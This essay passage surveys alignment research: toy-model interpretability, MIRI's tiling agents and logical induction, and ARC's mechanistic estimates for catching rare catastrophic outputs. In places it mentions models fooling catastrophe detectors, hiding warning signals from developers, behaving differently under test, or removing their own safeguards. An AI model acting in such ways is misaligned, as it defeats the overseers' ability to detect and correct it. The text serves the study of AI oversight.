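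A critic replying to Gao doubted that full understanding is possible. To be certain of an answer about a model, one would have to show that no hidden structure in it changes the answer, and a large model has too much detail for that. Another reply defended the ambitious goal, arguing that simpler methods are limited because developers who use a warning signal to correct a model also give it an incentive to hide the signal. A commenter on Nanda's post objected that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to do so before they had their theories.

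This dispute is partly about money and staff and partly about evidence, and both sides want some of the other's work to continue. In Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests, autoencoders did worse than a linear probe, which studying pentagons could not have shown. The test did not show why they did worse. The artificial data with 3,200 known features did show one way in which autoencoders fail, but not whether it caused the poor result in Gemma. A researcher with only the practical test would know to stop, or at least to try something else, but would have little idea what to fix.

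### Steps between the toy and the target

In *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* (2026), Ziming Liu suggests studying cases between toy models and commercial language models. Liu points out that researchers can choose separately whether the network and the data are simple or complex. The network with the pentagon is simple in both respects, and a commercial language model is complex in both. The cases in between are large networks trained on simple data and small networks trained on real data.

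Liu advises moving between the toy network and the real one by changing one feature at a time. If the two behave differently, the behaviour must change at some step, and finding that step shows what causes the difference. Liu gives the example of a student who was studying an odd phenomenon in an image generator and reproduced it in a tiny network with two-dimensional data. Nobody could tell whether it had the same cause there, so Liu suggested keeping the large network and cutting the data down to ten pictures, one for each type of object.

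Research on autoencoders has started to add intermediate steps between toy problems and real models. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generate artificial data on a much larger scale, in which features are correlated and some are special cases of others, as "poodle" is of "dog". The true features are still known, but autoencoders fail on these data in several of the ways they fail on language models. For instance, an autoencoder can reconstruct the data well without learning good features. One design even improved its reconstruction by exploiting the overlap between features, without learning the features themselves. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same data to check whether tests of autoencoders can distinguish a perfect one, built from the known features, from ones with random or scrambled weights, since a test that can't do this is no use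 on a real model.

Liu is probably too optimistic in expecting that large networks will be "almost trivial" to understand once researchers understand their separate parts on simple data. In the off-switch game, which has only a handful of parts, two changes that were harmless separately reversed the answer when combined. Changing one feature at a time will find the cause of a difference only if a single feature is responsible.

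Researchers also need a measure that keeps its meaning at every step from toy problem to real network. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, looked for one in language models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine training runs of each. Trott tracked attention heads that attend to the previous token (a word or word fragment). In all four sizes, these heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens, and somewhat earlier in the larger models. Their position in the network varied much more, so finding such a head in a small model would help researchers predict roughly when one will emerge in a larger model, but not where.

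## Trust in successors and logical uncertainty at MIRI

When MIRI turned to full-time technical work in 2013, its researchers were concerned with machines far more capable than any yet built, so unlike interpretability researchers, they had no existing system on which to check a toy result. They spent much of the next few years on two toy problems. In the first, an agent has to decide whether to build a successor that reasons as it does. The second is how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. MIRI has since moved most of its effort elsewhere, so its expectations can now be compared with what happened.

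MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Soares, gives a short argument linking the successor problem to AI alignment. An AI that can improve itself may far surpass human intelligence. Whether the outcome suits people then depends partly on how reliably the first version reasons about later ones.

### An agent that acts only on proofs

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) modelled agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals. They called them "tiling" agents because the pattern repeats from one generation to the next, like tiles on a floor. Eliezer Yudkowsky is one of MIRI's founders.

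A good example comes from a reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). An operating system must never overwrite a certain file, but it may rewrite its own code. Suppose it takes an action only if it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms T, that the action is safe for the file. Version 1 is considering whether to install version 2, which is faster but follows the same rule with the same axioms. To show that this is safe, version 1 might reason as follows:

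1. Version 2 takes an action *b* only if T proves that *b* is safe.
2. So if version 2 takes *b*, T proves that *b* is safe.
3. So *b* is safe.

Version 1 can establish the first two lines by reading version 2's code. To establish the third, it needs the principle "if T proves that *b* is safe, then *b* is safe". T cannot prove this principle in any case where version 1 would need it, even though version 1 relies on proofs from T for everything it does.

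The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. By Löb's theorem, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T also proves φ. Version 1 can therefore prove "if T proves that *b* is safe, then *b* is safe" only for actions that it can already prove safe. It would have to check each of version 2's possible actions in advance, which would leave little reason to build version 2. Choosing axioms that prove the principle for every statement would not fix this, because they would prove it for "0 = 1" and then, by Löb's theorem, prove that 0 = 1.

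The proof uses a sentence ψ that amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then φ". In symbols, ψ is equivalent to □ψ → φ. Logicians can construct such a sentence in any system that includes basic arithmetic. Now assume that T proves □φ → φ.

1. If T proves ψ, it can also prove □ψ, by checking the proof of ψ line by line. From ψ and □ψ together it gets φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
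2. Joining this to the assumption □φ → φ, T proves □ψ → φ.
3. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so T has now proved ψ.
4. T can check that proof too, which gives □ψ, and step 2 then gives φ.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the resulting difficulty for self-modifying agents the Löbian obstacle. One way around it is a tower of axiom systems. T₀ contains the basic axioms, T₁ adds the axiom that everything T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An operating system that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁. The version that uses T₀ cannot approve a successor that also uses T₀. In 2015 Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built a tower of this kind in HOL, a system for computer-checked proofs. They can make it as tall as they like, but a taller tower needs stronger assumptions about very large infinite sets.

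A second reviewer asked why this was not enough, since a designer could start with a very tall tower. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) replied that MIRI saw the obstacle as a symptom of the best available models of abstract reasoning being unable to handle reasoning about themselves, and that working around it would not explain why they failed. MIRI did not plan to run such agents, and its objection was not just an unwillingness to pick a big number.

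### What uncertainty does to the obstacle

In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Paul Christiano summarised the worry by asking why an agent that cannot believe "anything that I believe is true" should think its own continued existence is valuable. People function even though they cannot prove that their own reasoning is sound. One of the funder's advisers thought the obstacle probably would not arise for a reasoner that uses probabilities and judges its own reliability from the kinds of evidence people use. Soares agreed with most of this and noted that people more or less trust themselves most of the time.

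Stuart Armstrong had pointed out as early as 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, *Understanding Trust*, 2025). In step 1 of the proof, T combined two statements that it had proved to obtain a third. This step fails if "T proves" becomes "the agent is at least 99% sure", because an agent that is 99% sure of each of two statements can conclude only that their joint consequence is at least 98% likely, which is below the threshold.

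An agent that accepts a small chance of error can therefore trust a successor without contradiction, but errors still add up. If each version is 99.9% likely to preserve the goal, a chain of 100 versions has about a 90% chance of preserving it. Löb's theorem has no bearing on whether the error rate falls fast enough as the versions get better, which is a question about engineering and evidence.

Soares never expected practical AI systems to be theorem provers. He linked the two by arguing that any general intelligence has to reason about more than it can work out, including what its own code will do, and that logic was the best existing tool for making statements about programs. He added that heuristics would not automatically escape the problem, since heuristics that approximate an unworkable method probably will not work well either. This is a fair argument for studying self-reference,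 but it also shows that the choice of ideal method matters, because a heuristic that approximates probabilistic reasoning does not necessarily face an obstacle specific to proof.

### Betting on mathematics

Ordinary probability theory can't represent the uncertainty of someone who knows how to compute a mathematical fact but hasn't done so yet. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the claim φ that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, it follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. Under the laws of probability, a statement is at least as likely as anything that implies it, so a perfect reasoner must then be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2.

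MIRI's researchers first split the problem in two. One paper gave a method that respects logical relations, so the probabilities of two claims known to be mutually exclusive never add up to more than 1. Another gave a method that learns from frequencies, so after seeing many digits of π, it assigns a probability of about 10% to each possible value of a distant digit. Soares wrote that neither paper was particularly compelling on its own. The interesting finding was that the simplest methods for the two tasks did not fit together, and attempts to combine their advantages led to logical induction.

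Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. Each statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 30 cents on day *n* means the reasoner assigns the statement a 30% probability that day and will buy or sell shares at that price. A slow theorem prover outputs new theorems each day. The traders who deal with the reasoner are strategies that a computer can generate in polynomial time.

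A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit over time while its possible losses stay limited. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) counts a value as possible if it follows from some way of assigning true and false to the statements that is consistent, in simple logical terms, with the theorems published so far. A reasoner meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficient trader exploits the market.

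Suppose a program can output 0 or 1 but not both, and the market prices "it outputs 0" and "it outputs 1" at 60 cents each. A trader can sell one share of each for $1.20 in total and will owe at most $1, a sure gain of at least 20 cents. If the market keeps making this mistake with new programs, the trader's gains have no limit. A logical inductor must therefore learn to stop making it, even for programs it has no time to run.

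The definition also requires a trader's strategy to vary continuously with the price. Take the statement "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents". A share in it is worth $1 if the price is below 50 cents and nothing otherwise, so a trader that could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would profit at any price. With a continuous strategy, the trader has to shrink its orders as the price approaches 50 cents, and somewhere near that point it buys and sells nothing. According to the abridged version of *Logical Induction*, this condition lets the market avoid the classic paradoxes of self-reference.

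### How the algorithm works

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can produce such prices. In outline, the program does the following:

1. It lists all efficient traders and, on day *n*, considers the first *n* of them.
2. For each trader it makes copies with different loss limits. A copy with a limit of $*b* cuts back any trade that could take its losses past that amount.
3. It merges the copies into one large firm, in which the copy of trader *k* with a limit of $*b* has weight 2^−(*k*+*b*).
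4. It searches for prices at which the firm's trades that day can gain at most 2^−*n* dollars, whichever statements turn out to be true. Such prices exist because the trades vary continuously with the prices.

The firm can therefore never gain more than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1, in total. Its weighted losses cannot exceed $2. No trader in the firm can exploit the market, because that trader's gains would eventually outweigh the other traders' losses and push the firm's total above $1.

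In a talk, Critch (2016) described two of the many other properties that follow from the criterion. The algorithm gives high probabilities to provable statements much faster than anyone can find the proofs, so long as the statements are easy to write down. It also learns to expect its own predictions to be accurate. More precisely, if a logical inductor assumes that its price for φ will be above 90 cents on some later day, the probability it gives φ today under that assumption is at least about 90%. It does not need to work out the later price. A reasoner that kept pricing such statements at 70 cents while correctly forecasting a later price of 90 would let traders make 20-cent profits forever.

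Version 1 of the operating system could not trust version 2 in this way. A logical inductor trusts the later beliefs that the same algorithm will produce with more time, but this result does not solve the original problem. The inductor does not choose actions, so it cannot decide whether to install a successor, let alone one of a different design.

### Why the guarantees hold only in the limit

The criterion rules out unlimited gains but puts no useful cap on limited ones. A market can satisfy it and still misprice ten million pairs of outputs by 20 cents a pair, which lets a trader make $2 million. In the construction, the hundredth trader on the list, with a loss limit of $1, has a weight of 2^−101 in the firm, so the proof ensures only that its winnings stay below 3 × 2^101 dollars, or about $8 × 10^30.

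Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if you change its prices on any finite number of days, so its prices could be nonsense for the first 10^100 days. They acknowledge that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently, that its properties hold either in the limit or with poor bounds on how soon they hold, and that it is "ultimately impractical".

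One of the funder's advisers had already objected to limit guarantees when reviewing the earlier paper on logical relations. The adviser argued that a system that misses some pattern can be perfectly safe if it is suitably unsure of itself, while a system with a perfect limit can be dangerous on a real computer, because it can be certain of something it has not proved as long as more computing would correct the mistake. The adviser wanted to know whether a fixed system was behaving reasonably. Soares accepted that the perfect can be the enemy of the good, but saw the work as filling basic gaps with simple models. MIRI was "not looking for practical algorithms", he wrote elsewhere in his comments. He counted even an extremely slow method as progress, because the existing ideal, Solomonoff induction, cannot run on any computer.

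### The review of 2016

Open Philanthropy, a large funder, found MIRI unusually hard to assess, so it set up an elaborate review process. MIRI submitted five recent results that it considered especially good. Four concerned logical uncertainty, and one was Fallenstein and Kumar's tower. Four technical advisers (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) divided up the written papers so that two of them read each one. Eight outside reviewers, seven computer science professors and one graduate student, also read the papers. Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk at the funder, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and how it related to safety.

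The fifth result, logical induction, was the one MIRI thought most impressive. MIRI had not written it up and had asked the funder to keep it confidential, so no outside reviewer saw it. Dewey and Christiano reviewed it themselves after hearing a presentation, so this is the weakest part of the review.

Open Philanthropy judged relevance and progress separately. The advisers generally did not believe that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing the risk. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Reviewers found the papers nontrivial but unimpressive, and the advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The exception was the tower in HOL, whose outside reviewer guessed that only about 20 people in the world had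 the background to begin such a project.

The funder gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It called its low estimate of relevance "particularly tentative". It gave something despite the reviews partly because MIRI had worked on AI risk when few others did, and partly because Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

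Soares had sent the funder his predictions before the reviews. The table compares his predictions for the outside reviewers with what they wrote.

| Paper | Bad | Middling | Good | Outside reviewers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respecting logical relations | 20% | 60% | 20% | one unexcited by the problem, one "not extremely impressed" |
| Learning from frequencies | 35% | 57% | 8% | one found faults in the proofs, one found little new |
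| Approximate predictors | 40% | 35% | 25% | reviews very mixed overall |
| Tower in HOL | 25% | 65% | 10% | "an important milestone" |

He was broadly right about the lukewarm reception but less accurate about the tower, which he had given the second-lowest chance of a good review. He had also said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result on frequencies incorrect. In his reply he conceded that its proof was "a bit lax", and a colleague published clarifications.

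MIRI had also warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. If so, the reviews are weak evidence either way. Suppose reviewers would be lukewarm about real progress 80% of the time and about its absence 90% of the time. A lukewarm review then multiplies the odds of progress by 80/90, or about 0.89, which hardly changes them. The advisers' view of relevance is harder to dismiss, because they gave reasons that others could check. They expected future systems to learn to reason well from training, and expected that people would have to measure the systems' reliability rather than prove it. Ten years later, this fairly describes the leading AI systems.

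Soares did not really dispute the forecast. He thought most of the disagreement came from two other beliefs. He was more pessimistic about aligning a system whose reasoning nobody understands in principle. He also thought basic research could more easily change which kind of transformative AI came first.

### Dewey's second look

Dewey's own view in 2017 was that mature work of this kind had about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if researchers did little else, and about a 10% chance once he allowed for other approaches. He thought it was more promising to train AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve.

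One of his reasons was that he could find no case in which a complete set of axioms for ideal reasoning had helped anyone design, repair or explain a working AI system, although Solomonoff's theory had been available for decades. The closest he found was two accomplished researchers who told him they drew inspiration from AIXI, an ideal agent based on that theory. He also noticed that few AI researchers had taken up the work, though they had taken up other MIRI topics, including how to keep AI systems open to correction, the subject of the off-switch game. MIRI's isolation from universities could have contributed, and he thought philosophers had neglected its good work on decision theory for that sort of reason, but isolation alone would not explain why AI researchers took up some topics and left others.

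Soares answered that MIRI expected a better understanding of reasoning to help with many kinds of failure, as probability theory helps people who design learning systems today. It did not match each problem to a particular disaster. Dewey still favoured funding the work at roughly its existing size, partly because hardly anyone else would do it and his estimate might be wrong.

### What became of the programme

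In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI (2024) describes that push as a new, "engineering-heavy" set of research directions and lists it separately from the agent-foundations work that began in 2013, so its failure is not evidence about Löb's theorem or logical uncertainty. In 2021 and 2022 MIRI supported both programmes on a smaller scale and made no effort to expand its agent-foundations team.

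The 2024 statement put policy and communications ahead of research. MIRI's leaders thought the whole field was very unlikely to solve alignment in time, and wrote that little progress had been made relative to what was needed, "including at MIRI". This judgement about the pace of research in general would lower the value of slow theoretical work even if the toy problems represented the risk perfectly.

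The people who continued the work provide better evidence. Abram Demski, who had worked on logical uncertainty at MIRI, was looking for help with tiling by late 2024. He wrote in *seeking collaborators* that he had lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem, because results about probabilistic agents seemed strong enough and their solutions looked less suspicious. He knew of nobody else from the earlier work who was still studying tiling. Logical induction had by then given a limited tiling result, and he thought this area had the clearest open problems. But he could also imagine researchers fully solving it and still learning little about how people can trust AI.

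Demski was also dissatisfied with an earlier approach, in which MIRI's researchers gave probabilistic agents a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that lets a computation look ahead to the output of any computation, including itself. His objection is that, like simulating the successor exactly, the oracle removes the hard case, where the agent cannot predict its successor.

In their 2025 paper, Demski and colleagues replace agents that rely on proofs with agents that maximise expected utility, and ask when such an agent would want to modify itself. They use updateless decision theory, in which an agent picks the action it would have wanted to commit to before it saw its situation. In one version, the agent chooses a complete plan for all situations at once. They prove in a few lines that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if only outward behaviour affects the payoff, because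 every plan that includes self-modification has an equally good counterpart that behaves identically without it. But the agent makes every choice in a single calculation, so it never has to trust a later decision.

In the more realistic version, the agent decides one situation at a time, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory erased in between. Pressing green both times pays $10, pressing red both times pays $5, and a mixture pays nothing. If the agent is 80% sure that it presses red on the other occasion, red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4 and green is worth 0.2 × $10 = $2, so it presses red and misses the better prize. Demski and colleagues first assume such traps away, then criticise that assumption as "bold and unjustifiable", since the agent trusts itself only because they have assumed that its decisions are good. They replace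 it with more detailed assumptions and say that tiling theorems are still far from providing significant practical advice.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, from 2026, extends this work by replacing an agent that knows all logical consequences with one that learns them through logical induction. Under certain conditions, the average advantage the agent sees in modifying itself shrinks to zero over time. But the average would still go to zero if the agent saw a large advantage in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, which is only seven times in the first million rounds. That would be an excellent record for a forecaster, but an agent that might remove its own safeguards could need only one such occasion to do it.

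### Where the links broke

The record supports the view that the Löbian obstacle never applied to real AI systems. The obstacle depends on an agent that accepts nothing short of proof. Soares himself said real systems would not be like that, and the theorem no longer applies once the model includes uncertainty. As with Ising's chain, which lacked a dimension, the result came from what the model left out. The wider question of how to trust something one cannot predict is still open, and the 2025 work addresses it directly.

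Logical induction had a better link to the alignment problem, but the solution weakened that link. The goal was to reason well with limited time. Garrabrant and colleagues met almost every item on a long list of requirements, but their guarantees hold only in the limit of unlimited time. The natural next step would be guarantees for limited time, which the 2026 paper still lacks despite its other improvements.

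Deep learning was already the obvious alternative in 2016, as the advisers said. Its rise did not change the target after MIRI chose its problems, and should not be blamed for either outcome. MIRI was counting on basic research to steer the field towards systems that people understand in principle, which did not happen.

Defenders can reasonably answer much of this by saying that the programme aimed to develop concepts. Yudkowsky wrote before the review that progress in AI safety mostly looks like conceptual clarity. In his view, people first have to see that a problem is open, then solve it with unlimited computing, and only much later make the solution work in practice. He expected useful ideas to have very simple cores and thought the complicated parts of MIRI's proofs would not carry over to real AI. By that standard the programme did produce something, since it gave later theorists a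 precise question about trust between agents and a definition of good reasoning that does not require knowing everything.

The defence claims less than MIRI did at the time. Soares called a solid understanding of an AI's abstract reasoning "fairly indispensable" for safety, which suggests a necessary subproblem. Yet he explained the choice of these particular problems as mathematical intuition about which loose threads to pull. He hoped outsiders could judge such intuitions more easily once MIRI had a track record of solving problems or failing to. The solution to logical uncertainty that MIRI published that same month was good evidence of its judgement about which mathematical problems it could solve, but it did not reduce the advisers' doubts about relevance.

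## Mechanistic estimates at the Alignment Research Center

MIRI asked outsiders to trust its intuition about which mathematical problems mattered. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), Paul Christiano's organisation, also works largely on theory, but in 2025 it adopted a standard that outsiders can apply for themselves. Its methods should predict a neural network's average behaviour at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs would with the same amount of computing. So far, they have succeeded on wide untrained networks and a couple of tiny trained ones.

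### Failures too rare to sample

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) begins with a simple way to train a safer model. Developers build a catastrophe detector, such as a group of AI models that investigates each output at length and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. They then search for the kinds of input that set off the detector most often, and adjust the model to set it off less often.

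A model smarter than the detector might fool it, which is close to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. ARC has mostly put that aside to work on a different weakness: catastrophes may be too rare to find. If one input in a billion leads to catastrophe, a million random inputs have only a 0.1% chance of including one, so training will probably have nothing to correct. ARC plans to deduce the probability of catastrophe from the network's structure, without needing an example, and to train the model until the deduced probability is acceptably small.

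Suppose the detector fires only when three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10^−18. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes roughly three million runs, whereas finding a single catastrophe by chance would take about 10^18. But if the same inputs trigger all three conditions, the probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher. A 2026 overview by an ARC researcher similarly argues that a network can be deceptive even though no single neuron can, because deception depends on how the parts interact. The analysis therefore has to break a network into simple pieces and also show that the pieces cannot combine to produce something bad.

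ARC does not expect people to read these explanations. An explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, as long as an algorithm can use it to make predictions. Christiano gives a chess example in the discussion under *Returning to ARC* (2026). If asked for the model's chance of winning, the system would give a lower estimate in games where the model had stopped trying, but it would never output the words "the model is not trying to win".

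### The matching sampling principle

Averaging a network's output over 1/ε² random inputs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the output's variance. With ε = 0.01 and a variance of 1, 10,000 runs give an expected squared error of 0.0001. ARC conjectures that deduction can always do at least as well. For every network architecture there should be an estimator G, and for every setting θ of the network's parameters an explanation π, not much longer than θ, that lets G match sampling's accuracy in about the same time for every ε.

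As it stands, this is trivially true, because π could simply contain the answer. ARC therefore splits the network's input into a context *c* and a remainder *x*, and requires one explanation to work for randomly chosen contexts. If μ(*c*) and V(*c*) are the mean and variance of the output when the context is *c* and *x* is random, the requirement is

average over *c* of (G(θ, π, *c*, ε) − μ(*c*))² ≤ ε² × average over *c* of V(*c*).

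A context of 100 bits can take about 10^30 values, far too many for π to contain all the answers. The conjecture, called the matching sampling principle, applies to every setting of the parameters, so it is still meant to cover the worst case, as Christiano's 2021 method was.

ARC also requires G to be mechanistic, a term it has not managed to define formally. Its working rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose a network takes *n*-bit inputs, a rough analysis suggests an average output of 0, and a check of 100 inputs gives an output of 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimator with no further information would give 100/2^*n*, since only those 100 inputs have been checked. This is too low if the network always outputs 1, but ARC thinks there would then be a short explanation of why, which π could supply.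 The caution makes more sense for a model that might recognise the 100 inputs as a test.

The ARC overview gives an example from number theory. Let λ(*i*) be +1 if *i* has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. So λ(10) = +1, because 10 = 2 × 5, and λ(12) = −1, because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. The problem is to estimate the average of λ over the numbers up to 2^30, about a billion. Testing 10,000 random numbers typically gives an error of about 0.01. A mechanistic estimate could instead start at zero, on the presumption that the two signs are equally common and that different values are unrelated. Checking a value then moves the estimate by only 1/2^30. If the signs behave like coin flips, the true average is about 1/2^15, or 0.00003, away from zero, so the starting estimate, which requires checking no numbers, is about 300 times as accurate as the sampled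 one.

When ARC published the example, mathematicians had proved that the signs balance in the long run, but not how closely. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November 2026, and the hypothesis implies that the signs balance about as closely as coin flips would. This falls short of full independence but is enough to justify the estimate for large ranges of numbers. ARC believes more generally that whenever such a presumption fails badly, there is a reason, which someone could give to the estimator as advice. It calls this the no-coincidence principle.

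ARC aims only to *match* sampling because some behaviour has no structure to exploit. Suppose only the first ten bits of an input affect a circuit's output, and its 1,024 possible outputs are effectively random zeros and ones. If there is time for 512 runs, the best deductive method is to check half of the cases and guess 0.5 for each of the others. Its expected squared error is about 0.00012, which is only four times better than the 0.00049 for sampling. ARC hopes for much larger gains on trained networks because they have more structure.

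An explanation would be useless for safety if nobody could find it. ARC therefore has a "train and explain" version of the conjecture, in which a second algorithm monitors training and builds the explanation π along the way, in time proportional to the training time. If explaining a model took as long as training it, the cost of development would double, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding catastrophe.

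### Following a distribution through a network

ARC's most developed estimator is cumulant propagation. For example, suppose a ReLU neuron computes 3*x* + 4*y* and replaces negative results with zero, where *x* and *y* are independent and follow the standard bell curve. This sum follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation √(9 + 16) = 5, so the neuron's average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. This takes one line of arithmetic, while an average over 10,000 samples would typically be off by 0.03.

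The next layer is harder because its inputs no longer follow bell curves or are independent of each other. But a weighted sum of many weakly related numbers is still close to a bell curve, and cumulants measure how it differs from one. First-order cumulants are means, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and all higher orders are zero for an exact bell curve. The algorithm calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, keeps only those up to some order *K*, and takes the mean from the final set. Multiplying by the weights is exact, but removing negative values requires an approximation.

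Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, proved that this works for a large class of networks. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. For random networks of width *n*, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε², while their best algorithm takes time proportional to *n*/ε² when ε is small enough. The theorem holds for a fixed number of layers as the width grows, for inputs that follow a bell curve, and on average over the random weights. It also assumes that each neuron applies a polynomial to its input, but practical networks mostly use functions such as ReLU.

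Experiments with ReLU networks 256 neurons wide agreed with the theory at small depths. With two hidden layers, the best versions matched the accuracy of sampling with about a thousandth of the arithmetic, and with four layers they needed between a tenth and a hundredth. With eight, tracking cumulants up to the fourth order was worse than sampling. Nobody has seriously optimised ARC's code, so it often runs slower than sampling even when it needs fewer operations.

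The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues estimated how often a network's final value exceeds a high threshold. For events with a probability of around one in 570,000, their algorithm had a relative error below 30% while using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples require. That many samples would usually include no such event. They also used the estimates to train a network 8 neurons wide to imitate a random one 16 neurons wide. This worked but was a little less efficient than ordinary training.

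### A contest on deeper networks

ARC knew that its methods break down as networks get deeper, and in 2026 it ran a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve them. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best one to avoid sampling.

The main part of phase 1 used random networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), by the contestant jamesrahenry, compares the entries whose creators explained them. Among these, refined forms of sampling did best. Methods that tracked only means and covariances had a squared error about 40 times that of plain sampling, and more compute did not reduce it. A small error in the mean at one layer carried over almost fully to the next, so errors built up over all 32. Adding third-order cumulants improved accuracy 46-fold at four layers but only 1.3-fold at 32. Computing fourth-order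 cumulants at 32 layers ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes.

These results do not refute ARC's prediction, since the leaders published nothing. Their squared errors were around a hundred times smaller than those of the best published entry, so they may have used a method that nobody else thought of. Some published entries also used cumulants successfully in a supporting role. One team first ran a quick calculation to find neurons that would almost always be off or almost always on, then used its samples on the uncertain ones. ARC wants the best algorithm whatever its kind, but a hybrid that still runs the model on sampled inputs would give less protection against a model that behaves differently when tested.

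On 18 August, jamesrahenry reported that the results on networks held back for the final evaluation were still pending. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* describes a second round with networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, which should suit cumulant propagation better. That round closed on 17 October 2026, and no results seem to have appeared by early December.

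### Ten parameters and forty bits

A random network has no learned structure to explain. For trained networks, ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) provides test cases with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The family that ARC has studied most consists of networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. Each network takes in the numbers one at a time and updates a short list of hidden values *h* by the rule

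*h* ← ReLU(*Wh* + *vx*),

where *x* is the latest number. At the end, it multiplies *h* by a matrix *U* to get a score for each position, and the highest score is its answer.

The 10-parameter network has two hidden values and takes in two numbers, so its task is to pick the smaller one. ARC's analysis led to a hand-built version that is always right, in which *v* = (1, −1) and *W* has the rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1). If the numbers are 3 and 5, the hidden values are (3, 0) after the first number and (ReLU(−3 + 5), ReLU(3 − 5)) = (2, 0) after the second. The matrix *U* turns these into scores of 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position. For any two numbers *x* and *y*, the second score minus the first is 2*x* − 2*y*, which is positive exactly when *y* is smaller.

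In the trained network this difference is *px* − *qy*, where *p* and *q* are positive but take different values in six regions of the plane. In four of the regions, knowing which of *p* and *q* is larger is enough to show that the network is right. For example, if *x* and *y* are positive, *y* is larger than *x*, and *q* is larger than *p*, then *qy* must exceed *px*. The other two regions contain the line *x* = *y*, where the answer changes. There *p* and *q* need to be almost equal, and they agree to about one part in 2,048 (2^11).

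The error rate follows from this, because the network is wrong only between the line *x* = *y* and the line *px* = *qy*. Near 45 degrees, a difference of 1/2,048 in slope is an angle of 1/4,096 radians. The lines cross at the origin and form two narrow wedges, one on each side, which together cover 1/2,048 radians. Inputs that follow a bell curve are equally likely to lie in any direction, and a full circle is 2π radians, so the network errs on about one in 2π × 2,048 inputs, or roughly one in 13,000. This is very close to the rate ARC measured. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to get as close.

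ARC also measures how much an explanation assumes, in bits of surprise. A yes-or-no fact that was equally likely to be true or false counts as one bit, and a coincidence with a probability of 1/2^11 counts as 11 bits.

| Fact about the trained network | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of its 10 parameters | 10 |
| Whether each of the 4 entries of *W* is larger than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which of *p* and *q* is larger in 4 regions | 4 |
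| *p* and *q* agree to one part in 2^11 in 2 regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

ARC defines a network as fully understood if the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of selection that training put into it. Nobody measured that number here, but ARC thinks 40 bits is plausible because training probably had to make *p* and *q* nearly equal. The accounting is still useful because it exposes explanations that merely list cases. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so checking each one would soon take more bits than the parameters contain.

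The 32-parameter network takes in three numbers, has four hidden values and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every region separately. Its estimates of the network's accuracy were about as good as those from sampling with the same amount of compute. ARC believes it more or less understands this network, though it is less sure than it is about the smaller one.

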